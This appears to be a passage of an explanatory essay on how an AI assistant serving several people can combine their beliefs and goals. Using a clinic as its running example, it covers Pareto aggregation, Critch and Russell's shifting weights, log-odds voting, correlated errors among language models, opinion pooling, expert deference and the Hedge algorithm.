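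Economists have looked for a way out by letting people be vague about their beliefs. In earlier work by Danan and colleagues, each person has a whole set of probability distributions instead of one, and prefers an option only if it is at least as good under every distribution in the set. The group can then give everyone some weight only if all the sets overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility come in degrees. Each person attaches a score *c*(*p*) to every distribution *p*, with 0 for the most plausible, and ranks option *f* at least as high as *g* if

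E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*p*) ≥ E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every *p*.

A high score makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so far-fetched distributions seldom block a preference. This extra flexibility makes the problem worse, because Nakamura proved that the group must ignore somebody's preferences unless at least one distribution is *most* plausible to everybody. (The proof assumes that each person cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent.) If the pharmacist's best estimate of a risk is 10%, the director's is 11%, and each considers the other's figure almost as good, the assistant would still have to ignore the preferences of one of them.

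### Spurious unanimity

According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping the rules of rational choice for the group and dropping the Pareto principle. He thinks there is a more direct reason to drop it, which is that people can want the same thing for incompatible reasons. He calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to adopt the shared preference.

In Mongin's main example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Half of them expect the bridge to end a way of life they find backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing how they live. An international organisation is ready to pay for the bridge as soon as the people agree. Mongin holds that the organisation should not count their agreement as a reason to build, since at least one group is wrong about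 what the bridge would do.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, a man's expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, which is more than the 0 he gets from no duel, so both prefer to fight.

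The case for the duel depends on the two men disagreeing about the odds. If *q* is the probability that the first man wins, fighting is worth 6*q* − 5 to him and 1 − 6*q* to his opponent, for a total of −4 whatever *q* is. The first man gains only if *q* is above 5/6 and his opponent only if it is below 1/6, so they can't both expect to gain if they agree on *q*.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore limit the Pareto principle to options they call lotteries, where everyone agrees on the probability of each possible result. If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. They proved that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one, and its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The two sets of weights need not be related. Stricter conditions can rule out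 negative weights.

This argument supports the two-weight scheme. The clinic could give the receptionist 90% of the belief weight on late callers and the director all of the goal weight. The assistant would then expect 9.4 visits, worth £141, and would recommend staying open even though both of them would rather close. Gilboa and colleagues note that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1968. The experts on a panel may all prefer one option even though their average probabilities for the scenarios and average utilities for the outcomes favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

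To use such a scheme, the assistant has to learn people's beliefs and values separately. If the director and the receptionist each write only "I'd close at five", it can't tell that one expects few patients and the other places little value on seeing them. It would need to ask each of them how many patients they expect and how much they think a visit is worth.

There are other repairs of this kind besides restricting the Pareto principle. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines a condition that respects unanimity only where people's tastes agree. It also reports an earlier finding by Danan and colleagues that, under a similar condition, the group again adds up utilities, and each probability distribution it uses is a weighted average of its members' distributions.

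### Averaging is a poor way to use evidence

Gilboa and colleagues make a good case for separate weights, but a weighted average is often the wrong way to combine what people know. In Mongin's example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

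Suppose two people each draw a ball, with a one in ten chance that it is white, and each sees only their own. Both are asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who draws white will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, any weighted average of their answers is 10%. Both people reasonably concluded that the number was probably odd, but an observer can work out from their answers that both drew white, so it is certainly even.

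The same weakness affects the restricted Pareto principle. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses what Mongin and Pivato call *complementary ignorance*, in which people agree on a probability only because they have different private information. Under the restricted principle, the group should still follow them.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, found a further problem, which matters for an assistant that keeps learning. He returned to the duel but made the second man reckless, with utilities of 1 for winning and 0 for dying. He also added the possibility that the second man has a better weapon. The first man assigns probabilities of 0.85 to being stronger, 0.05 to being weaker, and 0.10 to the second man having the better weapon. The second man assigns these same possibilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that there is no better weapon.

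If the group averages its members' beliefs before the news and then updates the average, it puts the probability that the first man is stronger at 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If each man updates on his own and the group then averages the results, it gets 72%. The order changes the decision in Dietrich's example because, when the members' utilities are averaged too, the duel has an expected value of 0.08 at 83% and −0.19 at 72%.

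A geometric average avoids this. For each possible state, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's belief weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they sum to one. With equal weights, the group reaches about 80% in either order. Dietrich proved that, when there are at least three possible states, this is the only method that meets three conditions: the group updates by Bayes' rule, its preferences change continuously with those of its members, and it respects unanimous indifference at least when all members hold identical beliefs. Utilities still combine by a weighted sum.

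In Dietrich's result, the weight each member gets in setting the group's goals may depend on what the members value but not on what they believe. When members learn something new, the group's probabilities change, but each member's say over its goals stays the same.

A geometric average with weights that sum to one still can't solve the urn problem, because two answers of 10% average to 10%. An assistant that receives independent reports needs to treat them as separate pieces of evidence. On a yes-or-no question, the best weights for such evidence are log-odds weights.

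### Giving control to the better forecaster

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the full Pareto principle and reach a very different conclusion. They consider principals who agree on a policy for a shared agent before it starts work. The policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible sequence of observations. The principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, and each judges the candidates by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell have in mind uses such as "office assistant software jointly controlled by a team."

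They proved that a policy for two principals is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the agent always picks the action that maximises

*w*₁ · *P*₁(*o*) · E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ · *P*₂(*o*) · E₂[*U*₂].

Here *o* is everything the agent has observed so far, and *Pⱼ*(*o*) is the probability principal *j* gave to those observations in advance, given what the agent did. E*ⱼ*[*Uⱼ*] is the utility principal *j* would now expect from the action, by *j*'s own beliefs. The agent thus uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal, and multiplies each principal's weight by how well their beliefs predicted what happened. The result extends to any number of principals.

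The proof starts from the fact that principals can agree to choose between two policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Any point on its outer edge maximises a weighted sum *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂], calculated before the agent has observed anything. This sum is the expected utility in an imaginary world where a coin lands on side 1 with probability *w*₁ and on side 2 with probability *w*₂. If it lands on side *j*, the world works as principal *j* believes, and principal *j*'s utility is the one to pursue. The best agent in this world will use its observations to infer how the coin landed, and by Bayes' rule the probability of side *j* is proportional to *wⱼPⱼ*(*o*).

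Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this policy.

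A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's share of the weight is *r*, giving her the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and cutting it in half scores 20. The robot therefore splits the cake when *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the same person whatever its colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two choices tie, and Critch and Russell checked that no way of breaking the tie gives both Alice and Bob 27. With shifting weights, Alice and Bob start with equal weight. A red cake moves the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, which puts her share above 2/3, so the robot gives her the cake.

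When principals have the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the ratio between their weights never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case.

The shift can be large after more observations. Suppose the pharmacist and the director owned the clinic jointly and started with equal weights, and five deliveries in a row arrived late. If the pharmacist had given each late delivery a probability of 0.8 and the director 0.4, each one would double the pharmacist's weight relative to the director's. After all five, the ratio would be 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and the pharmacist would have 97% of the total. These weights apply to everything the two owners want. If the pharmacist would rather close at five, the assistant would now lean heavily towards that, although late deliveries have nothing to do with closing time.

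### Is the gain real?

Alice and Bob each expect 27 only because they disagree. If they shared a single probability *q* that the cake is red, the bet would give Alice an expected 30*q* and Bob 30(1 − *q*), a total of 30. Cutting the cake in half gives them 20 each, a total of 40. The bet is better for Alice only if *q* is above 2/3, and for Bob only if *q* is below 1/3, so, as with the duel, it can't be better for both under any estimate they share.

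*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that excludes bets like the one on the cake. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone wants it and there is some shared belief under which everyone would still want it. The reasoning is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and people who trade on incompatible beliefs can't all be right.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work with Russell, answers some of these worries. Critch grants that rewarding someone for accurate predictions by attending more to what they want is counterintuitive, and that many people would see mixing "is" and "ought" as a category mistake. But he derives the behaviour from Pareto optimality rather than assuming it, and principals who refuse it pass up agreements that all of them would prefer at the time of signing.

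This reply is strongest when the principals could refuse to take part. Critch considers two nations that might build one powerful AI system together or race to build rival ones. A bet that makes the joint system attractive enough for both to sign may prevent the race, which is a benefit even if one side has misjudged its chances. The clinic's staff, by contrast, already work for an organisation that has decided who sets the hours, so the assistant doesn't have to offer the director a bet on deliveries to win consent.

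Judging each person's interests by their own beliefs also lets rank decide questions of pharmacology again. When the clinic's staff all want only to keep the patient safe, the Critch and Russell formula is equivalent to averaging their probabilities using their starting weights. The pharmacist puts the chance that the drugs are unsafe at 90%, and the other two put it at 40%. If the weights follow rank and give the pharmacist 29% of the total, as in the earlier example, the average is about 55%. Weighing the reports by reliability instead gives 80%. So rank determines how much each person's view of the drugs counts until observations come in, after which knowing more about pharmacology gives a person more say over everything else.

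### How quickly a principal can lose

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent that settles a bet between its two principals. The agent moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move goes as planned. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five slips, taking the agent to the wrong square.

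On a lake where the agent never slipped, it set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The first principal had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so eight successes multiplied the first principal's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8⁸, or about six.

On the slippery lake, the first move went wrong. The first principal had been certain this could not happen, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once, and no later observation could restore it. A director who was sure a supplier would never be late could likewise lose all influence over the clinic's goals after one late delivery. Principals could protect themselves by never claiming to be certain, but a confident person with a poor record would still lose influence quickly.

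Desai and colleagues recognised that a losing principal might want to end the arrangement. At each point along the route, they ran 100 simulations to estimate what the loser could still expect to get. On the lake without slips, the second principal's expectations fell sharply only when the agent changed direction. On the slippery lake, the first principal could see after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1. These are two runs in one toy environment, but they show that both principals can like an agreement when they make it and one can soon have strong reason to break it.

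A NIPS referee for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) doubted that people would accept such a deal, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Critch had already conceded that Pareto optimality is not enough. A policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, because any change would leave the favoured principal worse off. He wanted later work to account for what each side could get without an agreement. The starting weights have to come from something other than Pareto optimality, such as bargaining or, in a workplace, authority.

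### What the principals know about each other

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Two referees objected that people may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough, and one added that they may not want to. Critch also lists the temptation to misreport beliefs as an open problem.

The assumption is hardest to accept when some principals know more than others. Mongin mentions Robert Aumann's proof that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, then their current probabilities must be equal. People who meet the assumption and still disagree must therefore have started from different probabilities. That is probably not why the clinic's pharmacist and director disagree about the two drugs, since the pharmacist has training that the director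 lacks. A director who learned how often the pharmacist is right would have good reason to move towards the pharmacist's view, and as they came to agree, they would have less to bet on.

Critch accepts that his assumption is unrealistic when Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. Critch suggests that she would then want Bob's information and might give up some control over the machine to get it, but he leaves the details of such a trade to future work. The clinic already pays its pharmacist to share their expertise, so it doesn't need to offer a say over the opening hours in return.

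## How much should a more accurate person's word count?

The assistant can weight people's answers to a yes-or-no question exactly if it knows how often each person is right and their errors are independent. Someone who is right with probability *p* should get the *log-odds weight*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The assistant adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's departments. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman thought it particularly suitable for reconciling experts with non-experts. Estimating *p* is a separate problem, so we take the clinic's figures as given for now.

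### From Bayes' rule to a weight

By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds that the drugs are unsafe by the probability of hearing that report if they are unsafe, divided by its probability if they are safe. The pharmacist says "unsafe" for about 90% of unsafe pairs and 10% of safe ones, so this report multiplies the odds by 9. The two colleagues, who are each right 60% of the time, say "safe" for about 40% of unsafe pairs and 60% of safe ones, so each of their reports multiplies the odds by 2/3. If the three people's errors are independent, the assistant can multiply these factors, so the three reports raise the odds by a factor of 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4.

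Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Let *xᵢ* be +1 if person *i* says "unsafe" and −1 if they say "safe". Then

ln(odds of "unsafe") = ln(starting odds) + *x*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *x_N* ln(*p_N*/(1 − *p_N*)).

The pharmacist's weight is 2.20 and each colleague's is 0.41. With even starting odds, the first term is zero, so the total is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.38, or about ln 4. This gives the same four-to-one odds as the opening example, so "unsafe" is 80% likely.

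If both answers are equally likely at the start and people's errors are independent, the rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of reports, so no other rule makes fewer mistakes. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) describes only the independence assumption as truly restrictive, because it is easy to estimate from data how common each answer is.

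The starting odds can still change the result greatly. If only one pair of drugs in twenty is unsafe, the starting odds that a pair is unsafe are 1 to 19, and the three reports raise them to 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. The pair is now probably safe, but the assistant should not necessarily tell the patient to take both drugs. If handing over an unsafe pair is ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, the assistant should advise withholding the pair whenever the chance that it is unsafe is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

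Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested voting thresholds on 174,384 votes by 28 language models to approve or reject cases. Instead of requiring a majority, they set the number of votes needed for approval according to how harmful it would be to wrongly approve or wrongly reject a case. This reduced a scaled measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50, even when they chose the threshold as if the models' errors were independent.

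### What the weights do at the clinic

The log-odds weight rises slowly at first and then steeply. It is zero for someone who is right half the time, 0.41 at 60%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Below 50% it is negative, because an answer from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer. The pharmacist is right one and a half times as often as the director but gets more than five times the weight. If the assistant weighted people in proportion to their accuracy, the two colleagues would outweigh the pharmacist by 1.2 to 0.9.

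With log-odds weights, the assistant always follows the pharmacist in this group of three, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote. The colleagues can't change its answer, but they affect how confident it should be. If both possible answers start out equally likely, the pharmacist's answer is 95% likely to be right when both colleagues agree with it, 90% when they split and 80% when both disagree. An assistant could use these differences to decide when to look the drugs up.

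A larger group could outweigh the pharmacist. Five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, and who all say "safe", have a combined weight of 2.03, still less than the pharmacist's 2.20. A sixth raises it to 2.43, but the drugs are then only 56% likely to be safe. Six such people will seldom all agree, and it would take about 40 of them, voting independently, for a simple majority to be right as often as the pharmacist.

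Less accurate people are more useful when the experts disagree. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two experts are each right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. A weighted vote that follows the experts when they agree, and the majority of the other three when they don't, is right 92.7% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is less than either expert alone.

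A person's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their influence also depends on who else is in the group. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best rule is to follow the most accurate person and ignore the others. If the least accurate person improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, although the other two people's weights have not changed.

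### When people make the same mistakes

Suppose the six colleagues who say "safe" all repeated the same website, which is right 60% of the time. Their reports then count as one piece of evidence, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 2/3 once. That lowers the odds from 9:1 to 6:1, so the pharmacist is 86% likely to be right. An assistant that treated the six reports as independent would put the pharmacist's chance of being right at 44% and side with the colleagues.

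People often share only some of their errors. A common approximation converts *n* people into an effective number of independent ones,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two people's errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts by a language model at a problem count as only 2.6 independent votes if ρ is 0.3. However many people there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) notes, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The formula matches how much the vote share varies, so it is only a rough guide to the group's accuracy.

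Strong correlations do occur, at least among language models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined three AI trading signals and found a correlation of 0.96, which made them worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal. A majority of three independent signals with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

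If the clinic's director and receptionist each ask a chatbot before replying, their answers may share an error even if the two people think independently and use different chatbots. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models.

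Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose errors are related into blocs. The assistant would find the best way to combine the answers within each bloc, work out how often the combined answer is right, and give the bloc a single log-odds weight. The six colleagues who used the same website would share a weight of 0.41.

Dependence can also make a group more accurate. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three people is certain to be wrong on each question, but nobody knows who. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, independently, then each person is right 60% of the time overall. Their majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent people of the same accuracy. If all three agree, they must be wrong, because one of them always is. So to find the best rule, the assistant has to know how people's errors overlap as well as how accurate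 each person is.

### One person, several reliabilities

The pharmacist's 90% may be an average over questions of very different difficulty. Suppose the pharmacist is right 98% of the time on common drugs, which make up four in five questions, and 58% of the time on rare ones. The average is still 90%, but the correct weight is 3.89 for common drugs and only 0.32 for rare ones. Two colleagues who were still right 60% of the time on rare drugs would have a combined weight of 0.81, enough to outweigh the pharmacist.

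A person's reliability can also depend on which answer they give. A cautious pharmacist might say "unsafe" about 99% of unsafe drug pairs but also about 19% of safe ones. If half of all pairs are unsafe, this pharmacist is right 90% of the time. But a report of "unsafe" multiplies the odds of danger by only 5.2, while a report of "safe" divides them by 81. An assistant that knew both rates should give much more weight to this pharmacist's reports of "safe" than to their reports of "unsafe".

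### When people report probabilities

People can also say how sure they are. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of their probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, *logarithmic pooling* instead adds up their weighted log-odds and converts the total back into a probability. If the weights sum to one, the result is the geometric average described earlier. If every weight is one, the method multiplies everyone's odds together and is called *multiplicative pooling*.

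The table compares the three methods for the clinic's staff, with equal weights and even starting odds.

| Reported chance that the drugs are unsafe | Linear average | Geometric average | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 40%, 40% | 57% | 61% | 80% |
| 99%, 50%, 50% | 66% | 82% | 99% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

In the first row, each person reports the probability that their own accuracy justifies, and multiplying the odds gives the same 80% as the log-odds rule. The pharmacist needs no extra weight, because a calibrated person's expertise is already reflected in the number they report. In the second row, two people have no idea and report 50%, which pulls both averages away from the pharmacist's estimate and toward 50%. Averaging tends to make forecasts less certain in this way. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) found that linear pooling generally makes the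 combined forecast more spread out.

The right answer in the third row depends on why all three people say 90%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that if they have the same information and interpret it the same way, the group should say 90%. If they have separate evidence, the group should be more than 90% confident, because it knows more than any one member. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for shared information and multiplicative pooling for private information. They think linear pooling can be a fair procedure but is hard to justify as a way of tracking the truth. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, likewise conclude that no single method suits every occasion. A real team probably falls in between, since its members share some training and sources but have seen different cases.

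Multiplying people's odds can count their shared background knowledge several times. Suppose all three staff members know only that one pair of drugs in twenty is unsafe, so each says 5%. Multiplying their odds gives about 1 in 6,900. Dietrich and List correct for this with a *calibrating function*, an extra factor in the product that can cancel the repetition and leave the answer at 5%.

They also point out a problem with changing a person's weight from one event to another. Say the pharmacist puts the chance of a severe reaction at 50%, a mild one at 30% and none at 20%, while the director puts them at 10%, 30% and 60%. If the assistant takes the chance of a severe reaction from the pharmacist and the chance of no reaction from the director, the three probabilities add up to 140%. To rule this out with linear pooling, each person's weight generally has to be the same for every event.

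An assistant can still use different experts for different parts of a problem. It could ask the pharmacist how likely a severe reaction is, ask the receptionist how likely the patient would be to report one, and multiply the two probabilities to get the chance that the clinic will hear of a severe reaction. The probabilities stay consistent because each expert answers a whole question, and the receptionist's estimate is conditional on a severe reaction having occurred.

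### Deferring to an expert

Suppose the assistant simply wants to treat the pharmacist as an expert. The usual philosophical account is the *Reflection* principle. If *P* stands for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and π for those of the person deferring, it requires

π(*q* | *P* = ρ) = ρ(*q*) for every claim *q*.

One rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt all of the expert's opinions on learning what they are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule fails for experts who are unsure that they deserve deference.

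Suppose the clinic has two pharmacists and wants to defer to whichever is the better judge. The older one is the better judge but is only 80% sure of it. Once the assistant learns that the older pharmacist is the better judge, Reflection requires it to adopt all of that pharmacist's opinions, including the 80% confidence on this question. But the assistant has just learned the answer, so its probability should be 100%. No consistent set of probabilities can satisfy both requirements.

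A popular repair, *New Reflection*, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose there are two possibilities, and whichever is true, the expert gives it a probability of only 20%. Learning what the expert thinks reveals which possibility is true, so New Reflection allows deferring to this expert, even though they would lose every even-money bet on the question.

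They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with that person's probabilities rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*:

E_π[*X* | E_*P*[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t* for every quantity *X* and threshold *t*.

A person who learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least *t* should also have an estimate of at least *t*. Following this rule is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

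An expert who has doubts can pass this test. Suppose the assistant is undecided between "unsafe" and "safe", and knows that the expert will be 90% sure of "unsafe" if that is true and 80% sure of "safe" if it isn't. The expert is closer to the truth either way, so the assistant does better by using the expert's probabilities than its own. Reflection fails here, because an assistant that heard "90%" would be certain that the drugs are unsafe, rather than 90% sure.

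In this account, the person who defers adopts the expert's probabilities but keeps their own utilities, which fits the separate weights for beliefs and goals described earlier.

### Deferring to two experts

Reflection also limits how an assistant can combine two experts' forecasts. Suppose someone would adopt either of two forecasts, *A* or *B*, on hearing it alone, and would take a weighted average α*A* + β*B* on hearing both. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that this is possible only if the person is certain that the forecasts will be identical.

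The proof starts with someone who has heard only that *A* = *a*. Their probability must be *a*, and it must also equal α*a* + βE[*B* | *A* = *a*], the probability they expect to have after hearing *B*. Since α and β add up to one, E[*B* | *A* = *a*] must be *a*. Swapping the forecasters shows that E[*A* | *B* = *b*] must be *b*. Therefore E[*AB*] equals both E[*A*²] and E[*B*²], so E[(*A* − *B*)²] is zero and the forecasts can never differ.

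Gallow suggests either ranking one forecaster above the other or no longer deferring to each individually, but the assistant could instead stop averaging their forecasts. If two pharmacists with independent evidence each say 90%, and the starting odds are even, multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%. The assistant can still believe either pharmacist at 90% when only one has spoken. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *how to serve two epistemic masters*, extend Gallow's result to a larger class of pooling methods and explore ways to avoid it, including methods whose result can lie outside the range of the forecasts. Gallow finds it implausible that two identical forecasts should lead to a different probability. That is reasonable for the forecasters in Gallow's example, who compare notes first, but not for people with separate evidence.

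### Trust within a domain

Total Trust in the pharmacist would require the assistant to expect the pharmacist's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every subject, including which appointments are free this afternoon. Dorst and colleagues also note that Total Trust is equivalent to Reflection when the expert has no doubts about being the expert. An assistant that totally trusted such a pharmacist would have to adopt all of the pharmacist's opinions.

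Trust can also be defined relative to a question, such as whether two drugs are safe together. This *local trust* applies only to quantities that depend on the answer. It doesn't require you to adopt an expert's exact probability, even if the expert has no self-doubt. The essay *local trust* gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster whose forecast of rain is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Before hearing her forecast, you think the chance of rain is 40%. If you learn only that she is at least 75% sure of rain, you move to 75%, but if you learn that she is exactly 75% sure, you move to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would rather let her decide any bet on rain than decide without hearing her forecast. But you would prefer to hear it and decide yourself, using 70% when she says 75%.

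Many decisions at the clinic depend on more than one domain. Suppose the assistant must advise whether to give the patient both drugs now or ask them to come back tomorrow after a check. The pharmacist is the best judge of whether the drugs are dangerous together, but the receptionist may know that this patient has missed the last three appointments. The assistant should rely on the pharmacist for the risk of a reaction and on the receptionist for the chance of a missed visit, rather than leave the whole decision to the pharmacist.

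The domains should be narrow enough that a person's reliability is fairly constant within each one. "Drugs" was too broad for the pharmacist who was right 98% of the time on common drugs and 58% on rare ones. But narrower domains leave the clinic with fewer past answers to judge each person by.

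## Should the weights be learned or written down?

So far we have assumed the clinic's figures of 90% and 60%. In practice, the director could write them into the assistant's instructions, or the assistant could estimate them from a record of past answers. This choice applies only to reliability, because authority has to be written down either way. The methods below learn from factual answers, and inferring people's preferences from their choices is a separate problem.

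### Counting right answers

Suppose the clinic has checked ten of the pharmacist's answers and found nine right. The obvious estimate of the pharmacist's accuracy is 90%, which gives a log-odds weight of 2.20. But on a shorter record of three right answers out of three, the same method gives an estimate of 100% and an infinite weight, so the assistant would ignore everyone else.

A Bayesian estimate starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how reliable the person might be before any answers come in. A uniform prior treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *k* right answers out of *m*, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2), as though the person had begun with one right answer and one wrong one. For the pharmacist this is 10/12, or 0.83. Other priors can begin with α right answers and β wrong ones, and Berend and Kontorovich proved that the best weight is then

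ln((α + *k*)/(β + *m* − *k*)).

With α and β both equal to 1, the pharmacist's weight is ln(10/2) = 1.61 instead of 2.20. A record of three correct answers out of three gives a weight of ln 4 = 1.39, which is high but finite. If the two colleagues each got six out of ten right, their weights are 0.34 each, and the probability of "unsafe" given the three reports about the two drugs is 72% instead of 80%. The assistant still favors "unsafe", but with less confidence because it is less sure of the pharmacist's reliability.

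Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a person's reliability. After nine right answers out of ten, there is a 90% chance that the pharmacist's true reliability lies between 64% and 97%. A person who is right only 60% of the time will get at least nine right in about one of every 22 sets of ten. With ten answers from each of the three staff members, the assistant's Bayesian weights would let the pharmacist decide alone, as the true weights do, for only about four in five of the track records it might see.

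Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five experts to see how much data it takes to learn the weights. They compared the Bayesian weights with the log-odds of the raw success rate, and with a cautious weight equal to the success rate minus one half. When they drew the experts' true reliabilities at random, the Bayesian weights did best throughout, and the raw log-odds overtook the cautious weight after about 60 answers per expert on average. In another experiment, they chose reliabilities that made the choice of rule matter as much as possible, and the raw log-odds did best from about 13 answers onwards.

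### The Hedge algorithm

Bayesian counting assumes that each person's reliability stays the same. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, doesn't need this assumption. Everyone starts with a weight, and after each question the assistant updates it:

*wᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *wᵢ*(*t*) × e^(−η*ℓᵢ*(*t*)).

Here *ℓᵢ*(*t*) is 1 if person *i* got question *t* wrong and 0 if they got it right, and η sets how fast the assistant learns. For the next question, the assistant follows each person with a probability equal to their share of the total weight.

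The guarantee concerns *regret*, the number of extra mistakes the assistant can expect to make compared with the best single person in hindsight. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound. With *N* people, *T* questions, equal starting weights and η = √((8/*T*) ln *N*), the regret is at most

√((*T*/2) ln *N*).

This holds for any sequence of questions and answers, even one that somebody has arranged to make the assistant fail.

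For three people and 100 questions, η is 0.30, so each mistake multiplies a person's weight by 0.74. Suppose the pharmacist gets one question in ten wrong and each colleague gets four in ten wrong.

| Questions so far | Pharmacist's mistakes | Each colleague's mistakes | Pharmacist's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 55% |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 75% |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 98% |
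| 100 | 10 | 40 | over 99.9% |

The regret is at most 7.4, so the assistant can expect no more than 17.4 mistakes. With mistakes spread as evenly as these, it would make about 14. Over 1,000 questions, the bound on regret is 23.4, or 2.3 per hundred questions. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case, although the bound is often pessimistic.

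A clinic might object to an assistant that picks whom to believe by lottery. The assistant could instead always side with the group that has more total weight, but the guarantee is then weaker. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), an assistant that multiplies a person's weight by 1 − ε after each mistake makes at most 2(1 + ε)*M* + (2 ln *N*)/ε mistakes, where *N* is the number of people and *M* is the number of mistakes made by the best of them. If the best is the pharmacist, with ten mistakes, the limit is 33 even with the best choice of ε.

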